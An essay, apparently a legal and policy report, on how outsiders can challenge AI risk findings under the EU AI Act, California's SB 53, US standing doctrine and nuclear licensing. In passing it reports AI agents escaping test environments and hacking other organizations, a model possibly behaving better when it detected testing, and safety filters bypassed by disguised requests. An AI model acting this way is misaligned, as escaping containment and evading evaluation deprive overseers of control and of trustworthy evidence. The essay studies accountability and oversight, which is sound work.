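An outside researcher's best hope is probably the scientific panel, which has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then designate the model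 as having systemic risk or evaluate it, but it doesn't have to do either. A researcher who found a way around Wren's filter could try to persuade the panel to send an alert, but couldn't send one directly.

These channels are of little use to someone who thinks a finding of danger was wrong. Article 89 allows complaints only about breaches by the provider, so customers who had lost Wren to a recall would have no grounds for one.

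The Act does require an appeal procedure in one other area. Private firms called notified bodies certify some "high-risk" AI systems, including certain biometric ones. Article 44 requires an appeal procedure for their decisions, "including on conformity certificates issued". A company would rarely appeal a certificate it had just received, so the phrase could be read to let outsiders challenge one. But the article doesn't specify who may appeal, to whom or by when. Makers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list, such as hiring software, assess their own products, so there is no outside certificate to appeal. Notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models either.

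### Going to the EU courts

Alder would have to take the Commission to the General Court in Luxembourg, normally within two months. The AI Office has no separate panel of experts to hear appeals, unlike the EU's chemicals agency, which has a Board of Appeal. The Commission's decision would stay in force unless the court suspended it. To get a suspension, Alder would need a plausible case and proof that it would otherwise suffer serious harm that no later ruling could repair. As in the D.C. Circuit, financial loss rarely counts unless it threatens the company's survival. ByteDance asked for a suspension in its case and didn't get one.

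On complex technical questions, the court looks for a "manifest error". It checks that the Commission followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and got its facts right, and that the evidence can support the conclusion.

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how hard it can be for a company to challenge a finding of risk. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to drugs used on people, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. The court upheld the ban. It held that officials may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but they needn't wait for full proof of the danger, and they may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. If the courts treat AI models the same way, a finding that Wren could plausibly help criminals would be hard to overturn, even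 if the evidence was mixed.

Challengers do better when they attack how the experts worked. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission consulted a group of experts and then refused to exempt a university's imported electron microscope from customs duty. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found the decision invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts had the scientific knowledge they needed and because the university could not put its case to them. Alder could use this ruling if the Commission ignored a sound objection to an evaluator, although the regulation makes such objections hard to win.

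The courts have much more power over fines. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction", so the EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This comes close to a merits appeal, but only on the amount of the fine. A provider therefore has its best procedural rights and its fullest court review in cases about fines.

#### Who may sue

Alder can sue over a decision addressed to it. Anyone else must usually show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Court of Justice set a very strict test in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). The Commission had refused to let Germany lower its duty on imported clementines, and an importer sued. The court held that the importer needed some attribute or circumstance that set it apart from everyone else, and that it had none because anyone could import clementines.

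The test is especially hard to meet for people who fear a danger that many others share. In a 1998 case, Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands challenged EU funding for two power stations there. They lost because the project affected them in the same way as anyone else living in the area. (Environmental groups have since gained a right to ask for an internal review of some decisions.) If the Commission accepted Alder's argument that Wren poses no systemic risk, the hospital would be in much the same position as those residents, since criminals could attack any hospital. The hospital would face similar limits if it sued the Commission for failing to act.

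A downstream provider might have a better chance of being allowed to sue. Since 1977, the Court of Justice has let some complainants in competition cases sue over the Commission's response to their complaints, because the rules gave them a right to complain. Article 89 gives downstream providers a similar right, but no court has yet decided whether it is enough to let them sue.

### What the Commission has done so far

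By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have announced any designations or Article 92 evaluations, so there had been no public challenge to one. It also did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Providers may still be following the rules. A model over the compute threshold is subject to them without a designation, and the Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on managing these risks.

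The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Some providers had already cooperated voluntarily, and IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes one example from before enforcement began. Dialogue is quicker and cheaper than a formal case, but it has the same drawback as Anthropic's negotiations in June. If a provider changes its model after a private conversation, there is no decision for anyone to contest.

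The formal steps have been modest. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesperson warned that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. In December it said it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

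If those inquiries become formal cases, the first dispute may be over whether the Act applies, rather than how dangerous a model is. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, so the companies could argue that it doesn't apply. The Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. A court could decide whether the Act applies without reviewing any test of what the models can do, and it wouldn't have to give the Commission the deference it gives on technical judgments.

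## Outsiders who dispute a developer's own clearance

Neither the US nor the EU requires permission to release a general-purpose model, so the only clearance is usually the developer's own. An outsider who thinks that clearance is wrong has no agency decision to appeal. In 2026 some outsiders complained to the state of California or went to court, but most could only read what the developer had published and write about it.

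### A biology finding that outsiders could mostly only read

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, although Anthropic's paper *Claude Mythos 5.2* acknowledges that people could misuse such models to create dangerous weapons.

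This was already a difficult call for earlier models. Anthropic described its judgment on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but a second opinion could change a finding this close.

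Outsiders can read a fair amount about the testing. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported biology tests in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model, trials that measured how much it helped people with virology protocols and a catastrophic scenario, and automated tests. A reader can check whether tests like these match the threshold and whether the conclusion follows from the results. MCNAIR, a group of outside reviewers, did this for Mythos 5.1 and pointed out how much the finding depended on evaluations run with people. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. An outsider could in principle rerun an automated test, but a trial with human experts is expensive and the result depends on who takes part.

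The results themselves are much harder to check. The full records could help someone build a weapon, so Anthropic has good reason not to publish them. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos. If Fable refuses to help a researcher with a pathogen, the researcher learns something about the filter but nothing about the model's knowledge. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the finding on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic didn't have to answer him or anyone else who read its evidence differently.

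### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders a firmer basis for disputing a developer's own clearance. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Fortune (2026) notes that it also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says this was the first launch the company treated as High, the lower of its two danger levels, for hacking ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

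The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. According to Fortune, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Midas said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It cited the safety report released with the model, which said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods.

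If Fortune describes the clause correctly, Midas seems to have the better reading, because the clause depends on cyber risk alone. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as engineering, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But that is a reason to amend the framework, which SB 53 allows as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI's reading also relies on a second finding of its own, that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

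Midas could make its case without access to the model because the dispute was about two public documents. For the same reason, it could show at most that OpenAI had broken a promise, not that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. A law like this also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and a watchdog would find it very hard to prove that Anthropic had failed to provide one.

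Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Midas could send its evidence but couldn't bring the case, and the attorney general didn't have to explain a decision to do nothing. By early December 2026, the attorney general did not appear to have taken any public enforcement action. The office may have investigated privately or accepted OpenAI's reading, but Midas and the public have no way to find out which.

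### The suit against five developers

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from building more capable models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this for days. Most of the other opening allegations come from the developers' own statements. For example, Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is a sensible way to argue without access to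 the models, because the companies can hardly dismiss their own warnings as uninformed.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- using AI to improve AI, known as recursive self-improvement
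- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The complaint also argues that all this is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or property of the community at large.

The plaintiffs want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems when the suit was filed. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Neither order depends on testing a particular model, so showing that its next Claude was safe would not be enough to exempt Anthropic from the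 first order.

This makes the suit ambitious, probably too ambitious. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for this injunction much harder to make. He points out that people can control a system without fully understanding it, as they do with aircraft and medicines. California courts can also decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on the leading AI developers looks like such a policy. A judge might be more willing to order outside testing before each release.

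#### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so a private plaintiff who only fears a catastrophe cannot sue under the law.

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threats from the companies' models. This argument has good support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court held that an association had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The developers will probably answer that a group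 founded to campaign on AI didn't divert any resources by campaigning on AI. That would be a stronger reply to the Alliance for Secure AI than to Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects.

If the argument succeeds, it might also help a group like Midas. California courts have let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes that give them no right to sue. A watchdog that had diverted staff could try this with SB 53, asking the court to order the developer to follow the framework rather than to impose a penalty. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 allows this.

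Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no formal response in court by the day after the filing, and the court did not appear to have ruled by early December. A separate suit alleges that some of the same companies illegally agreed to slow AI development.

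State governments can sue more easily because the lost-money rule doesn't apply to public enforcers. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states sued OpenAI for penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

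### Why a federal court would probably refuse to hear them

The nonprofits had a good reason to choose a state court. The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court takes to mean that a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal and either already happening or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a ruling must be likely to fix it.

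In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that reduced protection for endangered species in US-funded projects abroad. Two members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back. The Court held that intending to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is closer to the AI problem. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed the government would intercept their calls to contacts abroad, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. The Court ruled against them 5-4, saying that the interception had to be "certainly impending" and that people can't create an injury by spending money to avoid a speculative one. The Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, but it applied the rule strictly in 2024 in rejecting doctors' challenge to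 a drug approval.

The hospital that fears Wren, Alder's hacking model, will be harmed only if a criminal gets hold of Wren, gets past the filter, picks this hospital and breaks in, all in a way that wouldn't have worked with another tool. The Court in *Clapper* rejected a similar chain of possibilities as grounds to sue. In September, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that people could sue before a disaster.

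#### Small chances of very large harms

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 randomly chosen Americans. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, which would be a major scandal for many other products. But with about 330 million people in the country, each person's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 3.3 million a year. A court that looks at plaintiffs one at a time will see a trivial risk to each.

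Large membership groups have sometimes found a way around this. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying chemical, because statistics suggested that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result. This method works badly for a catastrophe. In the example above, a group of that size would expect about 0.15 deaths a year among its members. But that average combines a 99.9% chance of no deaths with a 0.1% chance of about 150, so the group could never say that even one member would probably die.

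The best argument for relaxing the rule is that the rule assumes somebody can sue after the first injury, early enough to prevent most of the rest. That is possible when a factory is leaking, but after the first injury from an engineered pandemic it may be too late to prevent the others, and no developer could pay for the damage. The Supreme Court showed some sympathy for this concern in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it let a state challenge the government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases and wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". But the Court also relied on the fact that Massachusetts was already losing coastline and on the special position of states.

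The best argument for keeping the rule is that both sides can point to a small chance of a large harm. A patient could say that a freeze on AI has a small chance of delaying the drug that would save her life, and millions of others could say the same. If both she and the hospital can sue, judges will have to decide how fast AI should develop, and different courts will give different answers. Elected officials are better placed to make that choice, and voters can replace them.

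This seems a strong reason not to let individuals ask a federal court for a freeze, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a request for a second test of one model, which a judge could order without setting national policy. Congress could also avoid much of the problem by sending such requests to an agency, because the constitutional rule applies only to courts. Nuclear regulators, for example, hear people who live near a planned reactor without making them show that an accident is likely.

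### Reviewers and employees with inside access

Some outsiders don't need a legal right to dispute a developer's findings because the developer invites them to review its work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR saw an unredacted version and published its review in October 2025. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic revised its account of the possible threats and shared more evidence after METR and an internal team commented on drafts. In 2026 METR reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again accepted the overall conclusion, but it was concerned that the model might have behaved better in tests because it could tell it was being tested.

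These reviews probably did more to improve a safety finding than any complaint or lawsuit has so far. They happened before the dispute became public, and the reviewers could ask for whatever was missing. But METR has no power to block a release, and Anthropic decides what to show it. A reviewer who can't rerun the tests also has to trust much of the evidence in a written report. The reviews were about sabotage, so they are little help to someone who doubts the biology finding on Mythos 5.2. METR did test Mythos 5, but Anthropic cites that testing for its conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research.

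More reviews of this kind may follow, because the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. However, EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction. A reviewer that depends on the developer for its next contract may also be slower to disagree, and the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have the same problem.

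Employees have inside access too. SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Connecticut included whistleblower protections related to frontier models in a law signed in May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026).

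Suppose an engineer at Alder knows that 12 of 200 disguised requests got past Wren's filter and that the company's public report calls the filter reliable. The engineer could report this as a misleading statement and would have a good claim to protection. A colleague who only thinks Alder's experts were too optimistic about Wren would have a weaker claim, since an honest difference of opinion may be neither a violation nor a specific danger. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who tells a newspaper. Even if a report succeeds, the attorney general or the company decides whether to re-examine the finding, and the employee has no say.

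### What an outsider can prove without access

An outsider with an ordinary account can show that a safeguard has failed at least once, as Amazon did with Fable in June. Showing how often it fails is much harder. If 6% of disguised requests get past Wren's filter, as in the agency's test, a researcher whose account Alder suspends after 20 attempts has a 29% chance of seeing no failures at all. A researcher who sees one failure in 20 can say only that the true rate is probably between 0.1% and 25%. Alder could call that failure a fluke, and it would have the records to check whether it was.

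Developers have reasonable grounds for suspending accounts that researchers use to test a filter, because the testing looks much like a criminal's attempt to beat it. Developers can also fix a reported weakness within days, which is good for safety but means that nobody outside the company can reproduce the original result.

An ordinary user account reveals even less about the underlying capability. To dispute the finding on Mythos 5.2, a researcher would need the model without its biology filters, the test tasks and probably some of the experts' transcripts. Charnock and colleagues found that even professional evaluators often lack this kind of access. So a developer can answer almost any criticism by saying that its full evidence, which the critic hasn't seen, supports the finding.

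A lawsuit is one of the few ways to get that evidence without the developer's consent. If the San Francisco case survives the companies' attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal test results and question staff under oath, probably under an order to keep hazardous details secret. If the court instead decides that the nonprofits lost no money or property, the case will probably end before the plaintiffs see any of the evidence.

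## Nuclear licensing: hearings open to affected neighbours

People who live near a nuclear reactor can make the regulator defend its approval in front of judges, a right that the hospital worried about Wren lacks.

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the US without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency's technical staff review each application and decide whether the plant would be safe enough. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 entitles "any person whose interest may be affected" to a hearing on the application. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board of three judges, normally one lawyer and two people with technical training, holds the hearing. The judges work for the NRC but are independent of the staff. The board can overrule the staff, so the hearing is close to a merits appeal, but it covers only the issues a challenger raises.

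### Standing and contentions

A challenger must show standing. For a new reactor, boards generally presume standing for anyone who lives within about 50 miles, because a serious accident could affect people that far away. For a smaller change to an existing license, the presumption applies only if the change could obviously cause harm beyond the site. The rule depends on how far the harm could reach, not on how likely an accident is, so neighbors avoid the "certainly impending" test that would probably keep the hospital out of federal court. Distance works for reactors because they stay in one place, but criminals could use Wren against a hospital anywhere.

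The harder step is to submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. Under 10 CFR 2.309, the challenger must explain the basis for the claim, support it with facts or expert opinion, and identify the disputed part of the application. The claim must also be one that could affect the licensing decision. Writing only "the concrete is unsafe" would be inadmissible because it gives no basis or support and doesn't identify what part of the application is in dispute.

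A challenger can't use a contention to dispute the NRC's own regulations unless the Commission, its governing body of up to five members, grants a waiver. A neighbor can argue that a plant will release more radiation than the limit allows, but not that the limit is too high. If the same rule applied to Wren, a challenger could dispute the count of break-ins but not the threshold of 20.

### Cracking concrete at Seabrook

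In August 2010, NextEra, the owner of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, confirmed that a chemical reaction was damaging the concrete in some below-ground walls. The reaction makes concrete swell and crack over many years. Seabrook was the first US nuclear plant to show the problem, according to the NRC. In 2016 NextEra asked the NRC to approve a method for analyzing the effect on the plant's most important structures. The method relied partly on tests of large concrete specimens at a University of Texas laboratory.

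C-10, a local citizens' group that monitors radiation near the plant, asked the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board for a hearing. It had no lawyer at that stage. In October 2017 the board issued a 100-page ruling that C-10 had standing, according to NIRS's *Seabrook Watchdog Group C-10 Gains Standing w/NRC on Plant's Concrete Review*. The board also admitted five of the group's contentions and merged them into one, that the Texas specimens didn't represent the concrete at Seabrook and so NextEra's plans for monitoring and inspecting it were inadequate. This is much like asking whether Wren's 23 break-ins on practice networks are evidence about real ones.

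The NRC renewed Seabrook's license before the hearing took place. In December 2018 a separate review, which the NRC later quoted, concluded that NextEra's programs for managing the plant's aging gave reasonable assurance of safety. ENR's *Citizens Group Files Petition Over Concrete Degradation at Seabrook Nuclear Station* reports that C-10 then filed an emergency petition asking the Commission to postpone relicensing. The Commission denied it in full, according to seabrooknh.info's *The NRC Denies C-10 Petition on Seabrook Station*. On March 11, 2019, the NRC staff approved the method with two conditions, and the next day the agency renewed the license until 2050.

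The hearing took place later that year, over several days in Newburyport, Massachusetts. C-10 relied on Victor Saouma, an engineering professor who studies this kind of concrete damage. NextEra had the burden of proof, as applicants normally do in these hearings, so C-10 didn't have to prove that the plant was unsafe. NucNet reports that the board needed at least two extensions to decide.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2020), issued on August 21, upheld the approval but added four conditions that the board considered necessary for the adequate protection of public health and safety (NRC, 2020). According to Senator Markey's office, the conditions required more frequent and detailed monitoring, engineering evaluations, and an analysis of concrete samples for tiny internal cracks (*Senator Markey Commends Decision to Require Additional Testing and Monitoring at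 Seabrook*, 2020). Ten days later, C-10 asked for further changes. The NRC staff agreed to one, deleting the word "significantly" from a condition, and opposed the rest.

The board accepted NextEra's basic method but found that the conditions the staff had attached to its approval were insufficient. So although C-10 didn't show that Seabrook's walls were about to fail, the hearing corrected a gap in the safety finding. The correction came 17 months after the approval took effect, a delay that was tolerable mainly because concrete deteriorates slowly.

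### Why the judges ask most of the questions

Reactor hearings used to be much more like trials, with lawyers questioning each other's witnesses. The NRC changed this in 2004, when it expected a wave of applications for new plants and license renewals. Its *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) describes the aim as better use of "all participants' limited resources". Under the main procedure now, the parties submit written testimony and suggest questions, and the judges decide what to ask. A party that wants to cross-examine a witness must file a motion explaining why.

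The 2004 rules kept the trial-like procedure for reactor disputes that depended on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motives. This suggests the agency saw cross-examination as a way to test honesty and memory, and thought trained judges could test an engineer's calculations themselves. Citizens' groups sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rules in December 2004, partly because boards could still allow cross-examination when a case needed it. Nobody used the trial-like option in the next two decades, but that is weak evidence about whether cross-examination helps with technical evidence. Psychologists have studied that question more directly in experiments.

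The contested hearing now mixes adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, because opposing parties supply the evidence but the judges do most of the questioning. The "mandatory" hearing is almost purely inquisitorial. The Atomic Energy Act requires one before the NRC permits construction of a commercial reactor, even if nobody objects. In recent cases the commissioners themselves have questioned the staff and the applicant about the staff's review, with no opponent present.

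A mandatory hearing can cover problems that no neighbour had the money or knowledge to raise. But the judges hear only from people who think the project should go ahead. In the Seabrook case, judges at a mandatory hearing might have asked whether the Texas tests were representative, but Saouma would not have been there to dispute the staff's answer.

### How often challengers succeed, and what it costs

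*Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), an NRC proposal to speed up hearings, reports that over 20 years the agency granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings in which someone filed one, although boards rejected most individual contentions. The NRC expects that about a third of future proceedings with a hearing request will reach a hearing on the evidence.

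If both figures hold, nearly half of the cases that get past the first stage will end before the main hearing. Some will end because the applicant supplies a missing analysis, which gives the challenger at least part of what it wanted, and others because the board dismisses the claim. The NRC's figures don't separate these outcomes.

The NRC held evidentiary hearings on four of the eight combined licenses (for construction and operation) that it granted for large reactors. These cases include only licenses it granted, so we can't tell from them how often a hearing stops a reactor. Challengers seem to win outright only rarely. Their best-known victory came in January 1984, when an NRC board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate because of doubts about quality control during construction. After an appeal and more hearings, Byron got its license later that year.

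The NRC estimated the average effort in each proceeding with a hearing request, including those in which it refuses the request. Multiplying its hours by its hourly rates gives these costs:

| Participant | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $1.8 million |
| NRC judges and appeals staff | 4,700 | $740,000 |
| NRC technical staff and lawyers | 4,150 | $660,000 |
| Challengers | 1,950 | $580,000 |

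The total is about $3.8 million. These numbers are rough because the NRC has no data on what applicants or challengers spend, and it assumed that challengers put in half as many hours as applicants. Still, $1.8 million is small beside the billions of dollars a large reactor costs, while $580,000 is a lot for a local group.

Delay is probably the more serious burden on applicants. Under the old rules, the evidentiary stage was supposed to take about nine months but on average took substantially longer, and it generally didn't start until the staff had finished their review. A new commercial reactor can't get its license until the board has ruled, so a hearing could add a year or more after the applicant was otherwise ready.

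People who think hearings mostly cause delay can cite these figures and the number of contentions that boards reject. The law firm Orrick called the proposed changes "a meaningful improvement" in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Defenders of hearings can cite Seabrook and a 1974 decision in which an appeal board at the NRC's predecessor wrote that public participation had often been of real help. The threat of a hearing may also make applicants more careful, though that is hard to measure.

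Hearings sometimes catch problems that the staff missed, but the available numbers don't show how often. The delay that hearings cause depends heavily on the kind of license. C-10's challenge took years but apparently didn't delay NextEra's license, because the law lets some amendments take effect before the hearing if the NRC decides that they raise no significant new hazard.

### Going to court

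A challenger who loses before the board can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal appeals court, but the court is unlikely to overturn a technical judgment. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), an environmental group challenged an NRC rule that required licensing boards to assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody had built a permanent store, so the rule relied on a quite optimistic prediction.

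The Supreme Court upheld the rule unanimously. It wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its area of expertise "at the frontiers of science". The NRC had helped its case by acknowledging the uncertainty and making cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, but it didn't remove deference on technical facts. If courts treat tests of AI models the same way, a challenger will need a good hearing before the agency, because a judge probably won't re-examine the science later.

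Many people can't get even this limited review. The NRC licensed a private company to store used nuclear fuel in West Texas for 40 years, and the state and a private business sued. The Fifth Circuit ruled for them, holding that they could argue the NRC had exceeded its powers even if they had not been parties to the licensing case, according to ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed 6-3, holding that only parties to the NRC's proceeding can ask a court to review the license, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

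Texas had sent the NRC comments but never asked to become a party. The business, Fasken Land and Minerals, had asked and been refused. Someone who is refused can ask a court to review that decision, and Fasken did, but it lost. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that both had participated enough to count as parties.

The ruling encourages challengers to raise objections early, to people who understand reactors, which seems sensible. It also lets the agency protect a license from review by rejecting a contention, so a strict admission test now matters more. The Court was divided on who could sue, but The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) points out that Justice Brett Kavanaugh spent nearly a third of the majority opinion on whether the license was lawful, and signaled support for the NRC's authority.

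### Faster hearings from late 2026

Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set a two-year limit for completing hearings on certain reactor applications. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to streamline public hearings and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year.

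The NRC began its reforms in November 2025 by repealing several procedural rules. It didn't invite public comment because it said the changes didn't affect outsiders' substantive rights (NRC, 2025). On October 30, 2026, it announced a larger reform, its final rule on contested hearings. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes three tracks, called Standard, Focused and Expedited. Most cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months. The rule was due to take effect around the start of December and apply to hearing opportunities that open after that.

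The most important change is that a hearing will start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application. The applicant could avoid a long wait at the end, and a group like C-10 could have a better chance of getting the conditions it seeks before the license takes effect. But challengers may have to present their evidence before they have seen the staff's full reasoning.

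Short deadlines are also harder on people with less money. The March proposal would have given a board 100 days to decide a case like Seabrook's after admitting a contention. The actual decision took about 1,050 days. That was longer than necessary, but 100 days is not long for a volunteer group to find an expert on a rare kind of concrete damage and answer a company's evidence.

The proposal would also have required organizations to appear through a lawyer, which would have stopped C-10 from getting as far as it did on its own. The NRC said that representatives without legal training often misunderstood the procedure and wasted time. It estimated that the full set of changes would cut applicants' costs by 16% and challengers' by only 6%, partly because challengers would have to pay for more lawyers. The final rule may not have kept every part of the proposal.

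The mandatory hearing has changed more fundamentally. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed the requirement for judges to make specific environmental findings. In June the agency adopted a policy that emphasizes early public participation and simpler procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). These hearings used to follow the staff's review and confirm that it was adequate, but would now come near the beginning, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). That may give the public a better chance to learn about a project. But the new hearing is a much weaker check on the staff than the old one, because judges can't test a safety finding that the staff haven't made yet.

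### When the regulator's own engineers disagree

NRC employees have a separate way to contest a finding. An employee who can't settle a technical disagreement informally can submit a written objection, called a differing professional opinion. A manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people who weren't involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one place. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official, and NRC policy prohibits retaliation.

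Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, used this process in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquake standards in its license allowed. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment would still work. The panel disagreed in 2014, mainly because the NRC had already accepted an analysis of the plant under stronger shaking from another fault. A senior manager adopted the panel's view, and the agency rejected Peck's appeal that September, with the plant running throughout.

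The NRC later released the case file, so outsiders could read Peck's argument and the reasons for rejecting it. He got a much fuller answer than Midas got from California's attorney general. But everyone who decided his case worked for the agency whose judgment he was questioning, so this was a reconsideration, not an independent appeal.

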